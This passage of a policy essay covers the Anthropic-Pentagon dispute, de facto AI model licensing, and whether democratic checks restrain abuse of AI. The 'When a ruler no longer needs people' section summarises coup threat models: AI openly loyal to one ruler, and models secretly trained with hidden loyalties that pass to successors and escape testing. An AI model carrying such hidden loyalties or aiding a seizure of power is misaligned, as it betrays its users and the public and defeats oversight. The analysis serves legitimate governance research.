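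The second point explains why "all lawful purposes" did not reassure him. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine these records with photographs and social media posts to make a file on every citizen, even if each purchase was lawful.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to local radio station WFMD. If so, Anthropic's prohibitions on these two uses would have restricted the military little in practice. The Pentagon objected mainly to a company setting them.

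Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon imposed any sanction, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

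The Pentagon had a reasonable argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Some critics of military AI partly agree. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies have been deciding how much risk is acceptable in military systems, and they want elected representatives and regulators to decide instead. But they also want stricter standards for military AI, and allowing "all lawful purposes" leaves the decision to the executive branch wherever Congress has passed no law. Amodei also wants Congress to act. The Decoder reports that he has called for new legislation on civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment.

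### The sanction and the two rulings

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

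Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on civilian work. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

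Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
| Court and date | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
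| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Ruling on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical result | Blocks this designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider ban on dealings with Anthropic | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

Lin harshly criticised the government's evidence, most of which was a four-page memorandum by Michael warning of back doors that would let Anthropic disable Claude during a war. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that it had gone much further to make an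 example of a critic.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a different form of the government's fear, that Anthropic could train a future version of Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considers necessary. Anthropic trains every new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old one forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Katsas read the 2018 law as making Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant.

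This risk is real, but the same reasoning applies to every company that trains new versions of its models. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive, subversive acts, not for a supplier that openly enforces its contract. Frazier (2026) makes a similar argument in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, based on how Congress described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

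In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant a rehearing. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

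### Did deregulation matter in the Pentagon dispute?

The case supports the worry that officials will use legal powers against companies that displease them, but it gives much less support to the idea that deregulation removes those powers. Hegseth, Trump's Secretary of War, used two procurement laws against an AI company and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, none of which is an AI regulation. Biden had relied on the same Act for an order that made developers report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order but left the Act in place, and Hegseth made his threat 13 months later.

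A supporter of deregulation could reply that a licensing law would have been worse, because a hostile licensing agency could have stopped ordinary customers from using Claude. Hegseth could shut Anthropic out of military work, but he didn't have that power.

Both courts looked at the same company, the same Secretary and nearly the same events, so their rulings also show how much the wording of a law can matter. The government lost under the law about adversaries and won under the broader one. The courts had different judges, who also disagreed about free speech, but Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. A carefully written law can therefore restrain officials. Someone worried about abuse should care less about the number of laws than about how much each one lets an official decide alone.

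The case also partly tests the argument about transparency. The public knows much about what the Pentagon demanded, but mainly because Anthropic refused, sued and got the government's internal documents into court. A company that accepts "all lawful purposes" has no reason to sue. If an agency then used that company's models for dubious surveillance, the public might not find out, and the company might not either, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests even while its prohibitions applied.

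Biden's reporting rules would not have changed this, since they informed only the government.

Neither court found that the government had used Claude for mass surveillance or had planned to. The dispute is evidence about one safeguard, a supplier's ability to refuse, and it suggests that refusing is very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

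### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's ordinary customers lost access to the models, as they might have under a hostile licensing agency, although there was no licensing law. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary testing and said that it created no licences.

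The department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can send abroad. The Brennan Center (2026), which works on law and democracy, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because an online company can't quickly find out which of its customers are foreign. Anthropic restored access to the models on 1 July.

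The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the government's action to security concerns. This is plausible, given the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model. A government that believed a new model would be dangerous in foreign hands would have had good reason to act quickly.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened of the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic. The government's treatment of OpenAI, which was not part of that feud, counts against this explanation. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted customers. OpenAI cooperated but did not want this kind of process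 to become "the long-term default".

OpenAI could still serve its vetted customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw its models altogether. The difference might reflect the models' abilities, the order in which the companies released them, or a grudge against Anthropic. Nobody outside the government can check, because it did not publish the standard it applied.

In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that these interventions amounted to licensing in practice, and critics on the left and right agree. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing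 to release information about the framework.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the National Security Agency's tests classified, since publishing them could help hackers or let companies train their models to pass. It's harder to justify keeping a company's customers and competitors from knowing who makes the decision, how long it can take and how the company can appeal.

Courts may offer companies less protection in a dispute over export controls than they did in the Pentagon dispute. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create compulsory permits without authority from Congress, and that judges would quickly stop any attempt. But Congress had already given the Commerce Department power over exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. A company can still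 claim that officials violated the Constitution, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, but it would have to sue the department that decides whether it can sell its next model.

### Few rules and little power

Both disputes happened under an administration that opposes AI regulation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case intervention, without clear rules, by a White House that had promised to get out of the industry's way. A government can therefore abolish its written rules for developers and still control them through contracts, export controls and emergency laws.

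Informal power can work without an order. Suppose a company loses $100 million for each week that officials delay a new model, and an official asks it for a favour, such as making its chatbot kinder to the president. If the company thinks refusing would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a four-week delay, refusing costs it $40 million on average (0.1 × 4 × $100 million). It will be tempted to do any favour that costs less than that. The official has made no threat, and no court will review the request because there is no decision to challenge. These numbers are invented, but an AI company that watched what happened to Anthropic could reasonably make such a calculation.

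A written rule can reduce the risk of abuse if it specifies which tests a model has to pass, sets a deadline for officials, requires them to explain a refusal and lets the company appeal. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether officials are delaying a model because it is dangerous or because they hold a grudge against the company. Very vague rules do little to help. In China, a company that has to uphold "core socialist values" depends on officials' goodwill almost as much as it would with no rules at all.

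Supporters of deregulation could say that this is a reason to remove the informal powers too, which would be consistent and would reduce this kind of abuse. But a government that thinks AI can help its enemies break into power stations is unlikely to give up every means of stopping a release. If it keeps that power anyway, using it under a narrow law that allows appeals is safer than using it through informal telephone requests.

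Federal deregulation has not reduced officials' ability to abuse power in the way its supporters hoped. It probably hasn't increased their formal powers either, since the laws used against Anthropic are older than the Trump administration's AI policy. Its main effect may be that officials use those laws without standards written for AI, which makes improper pressure easier to apply and harder to prove.

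### Companies as possible abusers

The people who run a frontier developer could also abuse AI, for instance by using an unreleased model to manipulate politicians or by training it to favour their own interests. Whether anyone could stop them depends partly on who controls the company.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is an unusually clear example. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a trust elects the majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. On almost everything else, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their own company, so public shareholders have almost no control. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their wealth, as each has promised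 to do, and lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

This structure makes it harder for investors to push Anthropic into abandoning its principles. A company whose shareholders could dismiss its leaders might have given in to Hegseth to save billions in revenue. But the same structure would also protect the founders if they abused their power, and outsiders would have to rely on the trustees to notice and act.

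Investors know all this because securities law requires a company to disclose who controls it before it sells shares to the public. No federal law requires a frontier developer to disclose what its leaders do with models they haven't released. The government would at least have learned that such models were in training from the reports Biden's order required, and losing those reports makes abuse by companies somewhat easier to hide. Someone would need access to a company's internal records to find out what its leaders use the models for, and neither Biden's order nor anything that replaced it required companies to give that access.

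## Does democratic pluralism prevent those who control AI from abusing it?

Most people who would rather see powerful AI in American than in Chinese hands are relying on democratic pluralism, not AI policy, to stop whoever controls the AI from abusing it. Suppose a president wanted to secretly use AI to identify everyone who organises for the opposition and work out whom to prosecute or embarrass. The president would need money, data, an AI system, legal cover and staff, and different people control most of these.

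### How each check would work

Congress controls the programme's funding and can make officials testify, ban the programme by law and, in the extreme case, remove the president. It uses these powers only when enough members want to, so this check is weakest when the president's party holds both houses.

Courts can order the programme to stop, and federal judges serve for life, so they have less to fear from the president than officials do. But someone has to sue first, and people can't sue over government surveillance they don't know about. Judges also rule on one legal basis at a time. After the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law, as Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Democracy Report 2026*.

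The states run many of the country's police forces and hold records the president would want, such as driving licences and voter rolls. A governor from the other party can resist handing over those records, and state prosecutors can charge people with state crimes, which a president cannot pardon.

A supplier can refuse to help, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Competition between AI companies makes it less likely that one of them will have capabilities nobody else can match, but it also gives the president more companies to ask. If five companies could build the system the president wanted and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be about 3%.

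Journalists can expose the programme, and voters can then elect people who will end it. But voters can only punish what they know about, and a president who cannot run again has less reason to fear them.

The programme would also need people to run it, any of whom might refuse, stall or leak. This protection grows quickly with the number of people involved. If 200 people know the secret and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 13%, compared with 95% if only five people know.

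American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 shows how these checks work and how slow they can be. The National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. From 2006 a special court, which heard only the government's side, approved the collection. The public had no official confirmation until June 2013, when journalists published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The courts and Congress acted within two years of the leak, but the programme had run for almost twelve years before it.

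### One party above the checks

China also has a legislature, courts, newspapers, provinces and large private companies, but the Communist Party stands above nearly all of them. Party committees supervise the courts, and in 2017 the country's chief justice told judges to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the president's two-term limit, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay in office. A 2017 law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and a Chinese company that refused could not expect a court to take its side.

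Chinese leaders face some limits, but none of these gives citizens a reliable way to stop the Party itself. Local officials can delay carrying out orders, and the government lifted its strict Covid controls soon after street protests in November 2022. A 2021 law restricts what companies may do with personal data, while the United States has no comprehensive federal law of this kind.

The clearest evidence of what can happen without a way to prevent those who control AI from abusing it comes from Xinjiang, where police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used to access the system and examined the app's code. The platform combined data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and home visits. It flagged people for officers to investigate because of lawful behaviour, such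 as using too much electricity or seldom using their front door.

In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures, according to an internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government calls the camps vocational centres for preventing terrorism and said in 2019 that all the trainees had graduated.

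This technology was crude by today's standards, and officials still typed in much of the data, visited the homes and made the arrests. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, the best models enable "automated repression at scale", which would presumably need far fewer officials.

American police have singled out a religious minority too. After 2001 a unit of the New York police mapped where Muslims lived, ate and prayed, mostly with informants and plain-clothes officers. The Associated Press exposed this in 2011, Muslim residents sued, and the police closed the unit in 2014. The police did not send whole neighbourhoods to camps, so the harm was far smaller than in Xinjiang. Unlike Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the people affected could also read about the surveillance, hire lawyers and obtain a settlement.

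### How strong are the American checks now?

Several organisations rate how well such checks work in each country. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country to score several hundred indicators, typically with five or more experts per indicator. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the strength of courts, legislatures and civil liberties. Analysts at Freedom House, a pro-democracy group in Washington, give each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and other experts review their work.

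The Pew Research Center put the American scores from both side by side with those of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

| Rating of the United States | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

China scored 0.04 on V-Dem's index for 2025 and ranked 171st of 179 countries, with no significant change over ten years. Freedom House gave it 9 points in its 2025 edition, down from 15 in 2017. The United States ranked 51st on V-Dem's index, down from 20th a year earlier. V-Dem's range for the American score, from 0.51 to 0.62, is far above China's.

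The fall was steepest in the checks that would matter most against the president in the example. According to Nord and colleagues, the score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, its lowest level in more than a century. The courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. He also dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate misconduct from inside the government, at at least 17 agencies.

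V-Dem and Freedom House disagree about how serious this is. The American score fell by 24% on V-Dem's index in 2025 but by less than 4% on Freedom House's. V-Dem no longer counts the United States as a liberal democracy, but Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates it Free. Even so, the American score of 81 is the lowest since Freedom House adopted its 100-point scale in 2002 and equals South Africa's, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026).

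All these ratings depend heavily on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have pointed out that more objective measures of democracy worldwide, such as how often governments lose elections, show little decline, and have argued that experts may have become more pessimistic. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the American fall, but a weaker reason to doubt its direction, since the dismissals and executive orders are documented.

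V-Dem rescores elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. Staffan Lindberg, the political scientist who founded V-Dem, called the 2026 midterms a "critical test" in V-Dem's announcement of the report (2026). He warned that the American rating will fall even further if the scores for elections decline too. Midterms also give voters a chance to put the president's opponents in control of Congress, which has the power to investigate him, but voters have to wait two years for that chance.

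The gap between the countries and the trend within the United States matter for different decisions. If somebody built an extremely powerful AI system tomorrow, an American president who tried to abuse it would meet far more resistance than Xi would. But a person choosing whom to trust with AI in 2030 has to guess what American institutions will be like by then. Three more years like 2025 would take the United States down to China's score on V-Dem's index, but that is very unlikely because such large falls are rare. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 followed a bigger drop.

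### When a ruler no longer needs people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and engineers to keep the power on. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of all these people, so a ruler would no longer have to worry that they might refuse. They describe three ways this could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

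A head of government could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Human soldiers swear an oath to the constitution, and some will refuse an illegal order. If a president replaced them with autonomous weapons that obeyed the commander-in-chief, nobody would be left to refuse. Replacing civil servants with AI systems would likewise remove people who can slow down or expose an improper order.

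AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A few people at a frontier developer might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries might install such systems for years before the people behind them exploited the loyalty. Testers might not find it, because the model would behave normally until then.

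Finally, a small group could have capabilities that nobody else can match. The head of a leading AI project might be able to set millions of copies of an unreleased model to work on hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. Everyone else would have only older models to defend themselves with.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and a full version would need machines that can replace soldiers as well as office workers. AI can do surveillance and administration without robots, so it could weaken the human checks in those areas sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a slower danger. Governments have historically had a reason to listen to their citizens because they needed them to work, fight and come up with ideas. If AI does those things, governments would lose that reason even without a coup.

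An important objection is that the president's opponents will have AI too. Courts, states, journalists and rival companies could use it to find hidden loyalties, search government records and defend their computers. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the would-be abuser is. A national lead over China is much less dangerous in this respect if several American companies share it than if a single company or secret government project holds it.

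Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several institutions. Amodei makes similar proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and place those used abroad under the authority of courts and legislation as well as commanders, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. He also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

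AI could be a better check than people if these proposals worked. A ruler can replace unwilling officers one at a time, but if every copy of a model refuses an unlawful order, the ruler can't replace it with a copy that will obey. But whoever can retrain the model can remove the refusal from every copy at once. Someone independent would therefore have to control changes to the model and have enough access to detect secret ones.

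### Could an American superintelligence end American democracy?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, raise a similar worry about the race with China. Advocates of a race assume that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other military, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, and argue that the few people in control of the system, whether in a company, a government project or part of the security establishment, could then also overpower the rest of the United States. A coup would become far more likely, and democracy would survive only if those people were competent and chose to preserve it.

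Racing adds to the danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to decide who should control the system before it existed. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could effectively limit so much power even with more time. If no one could, the best outcome might be an enlightened despot.

Presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945, which no domestic opponent could match, and none has used them to take over the country. But a president could presumably use a superintelligence to arrest judges and run the tax office, which nuclear weapons can't do.

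A better objection is that the argument depends on a very sudden leap in capability. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that if progress were gradual, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive military advantage. The same should be true of rival institutions inside the United States, as long as they have access to good models.

The argument also doesn't make a Chinese superintelligence more attractive, because power in China is already concentrated. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the United States stayed liberal and democratic. They would prefer that neither country build a superintelligence, under an agreement that both could verify.

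### Amodei's ranking of possible abusers

In his January 2026 essay, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Amodei ranks those he most fears might use AI to seize power: the CCP, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other autocracies, then AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, he puts China first because it combines an autocratic government and a surveillance state with AI second only to America's. His ranking of democracies above other autocracies suggests that he gives a lot of weight to capability, since he worries more about a government with excellent AI, even if it has strong checks, than about one with mediocre AI and no checks.

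Amodei admits it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. They control large data centres, know best how to use their models and talk every day to many millions of people, whom they could "brainwash". Mowshowitz finds it curious that they are only fourth. A frontier developer has each new model before any government does. By June, Amodei was writing that neither companies nor governments could safely have full control of AI.

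Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda follow from this rule. He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, since a democracy might need them to defend itself. The Decoder reports that his main worry about drone armies is too few "fingers on the button". Davidson and his co-authors raise the same concern, that too few people would be in a position to refuse orders.

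The rule is useful as a standard, but a president who wanted to spy on opponents would deny that doing so made America anything like China. Someone else would have to decide whether it did, so the rule depends on the checks it is meant to protect.

Democratic pluralism mostly restricts what a democracy does at home. According to The Decoder, Amodei thinks democracies may use the same tools against foreign autocracies, and he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" those governments from the inside.

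### Less likely to be abused, but for whom?

American citizens can vote, sue and complain to a member of Congress. Non-citizens living in the United States can also sue and have many of the same constitutional rights, but they can't vote in federal elections and the government can deport them. The Decoder reports that immigration officers already use Palantir software to find migrants. Nord and colleagues describe thousands of lawsuits over due process in the deportation campaign and at least 32 deaths in immigration custody in 2025.

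Foreigners abroad have much less protection, and they cannot vote in American elections. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Under a 2008 law, intelligence agencies could collect foreigners' messages without a separate warrant for each person. The government reported targeting about 292,000 people this way in 2024.

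China offers foreigners no better protection, and its security services have threatened exiles by pressuring their relatives at home. A Uyghur who has escaped to Istanbul has good reason to prefer American AI. A Venezuelan who remembers the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, in which the American military reportedly used Claude, might feel differently, depending partly on what they thought of Maduro. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

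International polls suggest that people elsewhere don't trust America very much on AI, though they trust it somewhat more than China. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. General opinion of the two powers was closer. In ten high-income countries that Pew surveys regularly, 35% had a favourable view of the United States in 2025, down from 51% a year earlier, and 32% had a favourable view of China, up from 23%. These opinions don't show which government will behave better, but they do show that many of America's allies don't take its good intentions for granted.

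Defenders of American leadership can answer that foreigners benefit indirectly from checks on American power. In 2004, journalists published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The prisoners had no vote in American elections, but American voters were ashamed, and the next year Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in American custody anywhere in the world. Chinese newspapers could not publish an equivalent story about their own army.

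Allies also have leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because doing so requires other countries' land, electricity, capital and supply chains. Partners could make their help conditional on how America uses AI. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties.

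Europe has already used this kind of leverage over surveillance. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no proper way to challenge American spying. American companies needed a new agreement, so in 2022 Biden placed limits on the surveillance of foreigners and created a special court to hear their complaints. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the board that helps oversee these protections, leaving it without a quorum.

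That court hears complaints only from people in countries the United States has approved, most of them in Europe. Countries that supply nothing America needs can't bargain for the same treatment. Amodei proposes to make staying outside the coalition "less and less attractive" until they join.

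## Does democratic pluralism also prevent accidents?

Courts, journalists and opposition politicians restrain a president by obstructing what the president wants to do. Nobody wants an accident, so preventing one depends mostly on people discovering a danger and telling someone who can deal with it. Open societies ought to be good at this. An engineer who finds a flaw can go to a newspaper, a victim can sue, outside researchers can test the product, and opposition politicians gain by exposing what the government missed. The company or ministry responsible may prefer to keep quiet, but it can't silence all of them.

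Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, applied this idea to AI and other new technologies in *The future of emerging technologies*, a November 2025 Stanford Engineering podcast episode. She expected some mistakes and said "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", with its congressional hearings and investigative reporting. She predicted that China would hide its mistakes and lie about them, as she said it had done with Covid.

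Rice gave this as a reason for regulating lightly, which is a little odd, because committees, reporters and customers can't respond to an accident they never hear about. Her argument could support light rules on what companies build, but only if disclosure rules are fairly strict.

Erich Grunewald made a similar case in the LessWrong thread that Tomás B. started. He thought the world would be less likely to learn of "warning shots" in China, meaning accidents small enough to survive but that reveal a larger danger. Another commenter replied that the top companies are "equally opaque" because they publish little wherever they are. That overstates the similarity, since American companies publish much more about safety than Chinese ones do, but companies in both countries mostly choose what outsiders learn.

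The best-known argument of this kind is the economist Amartya Sen's argument about famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) he wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Famines are fairly easy to prevent if a government tries, and a government that faces elections and newspapers has good reason to try. Such a government is also better informed. During the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which killed perhaps 30 million people, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and censorship misled the government as well as the public. By Sen's account, the authorities at one point believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

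Sen also saw the limits of this protection. India has had no major famine since independence, but Sen and Jean Drèze estimated in 1989 that because its ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it had as many extra deaths about every eight years as the Chinese famine caused in total. Newspapers report famines but usually overlook chronic hunger. If AI accidents are similar, a free press will be good at exposing agents that attack a company, but bad at noticing a gradual loss of understanding of how the models work.

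### What earlier disasters suggest

Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would lose 764 fewer people a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to politics. Democracies tend to be richer and have better hospitals, so a simple count of disaster deaths would make democracy look more protective than it is. Governments that censor the news may also under-report deaths, which would hide part of democracy's advantage.

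Governments can save many lives in earthquakes by enforcing building codes, and they have more reason to do so where strong earthquakes are common. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (2011), Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper accounted for this and for income, and found that earthquakes killed more people under corrupt governments and in autocracies whose ruling parties were weakly institutionalised. The Chinese Communist Party is old and highly organised, so this result is weaker evidence against China than against a typical dictatorship.

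*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, 2002) compares 16 Indian states, which share a constitution, between 1958 and 1992 to see what the press contributes. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production went with a 1% rise in the food the government distributed. At the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was about 2.3%. States with more newspaper readers differ in other ways, but this is quite good evidence for Sen's mechanism.

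All three studies concern disasters with outside causes, so they test preparation and relief rather than whether an organisation notices its own mistakes. The two most famous nuclear accidents are a closer comparison for AI accidents.

| | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | In 1977 operators at a similar plant made the same mistake, but nobody told the staff at Three Mile Island | In 1975 an accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type revealed related design faults, but nobody told the staff at Chernobyl |
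| First public news | About five hours after the accident began | Almost three days after the explosion, once a Swedish plant had detected the radiation |
| Explanation | A presidential commission criticised the company and its regulator within seven months | A Soviet report mainly blamed the operators, and international experts put more blame on the design six years later |

Americans learned of the Three Mile Island accident, and got an honest explanation of it, much sooner than Soviet citizens did after Chernobyl. But in both countries, warnings had failed to reach the people who needed them. Chernobyl did far more damage mainly because its reactor was less stable and had no full containment building.

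Democracies can also be secretive about a technology they consider vital to defence. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, held back the full report, and the public did not see it until 1988. The more the United States treats AI as a military secret, the less Rice's hearings and reporters can uncover.

Aviation fits less well with the view that safety depends on democracy. Chinese airlines went more than 11 years without a fatal crash before March 2022, when a China Eastern jet dived into a hillside and killed 132 people. China has not published a full explanation of the crash. It probably achieved its good record partly by adopting lessons from other countries' open investigations. If so, that is encouraging for AI, because Chinese developers could learn from American disclosures in the same way.

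China was also the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019, a day after the type's second fatal crash in five months. The American regulator waited until 13 March. Neither country had grounded it after the first crash, which killed 189 people. China had less to lose because Boeing is an American company, and the two countries were in a trade dispute. Congress later investigated and published a long account of how Boeing and the regulator had missed the fault, so the United States did more to explain the crashes, although it was slower to ground the aircraft.

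### Would the Communist Party stop a rogue AI sooner?

A government that doesn't need to persuade anyone can act fast, and Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the Chinese government wants to be able to act fast on AI. In Patel's *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a podcast from May 2025, he says that Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology, told Davos that China couldn't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih believes the Party is afraid that someone, possibly one of its own members, will use AI to take away its power. He expects the Party to place people in every agency and company that uses AI, with the job of stopping the system if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already shut down its AI, because every major Chinese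 internet company has a team with that kind of power.

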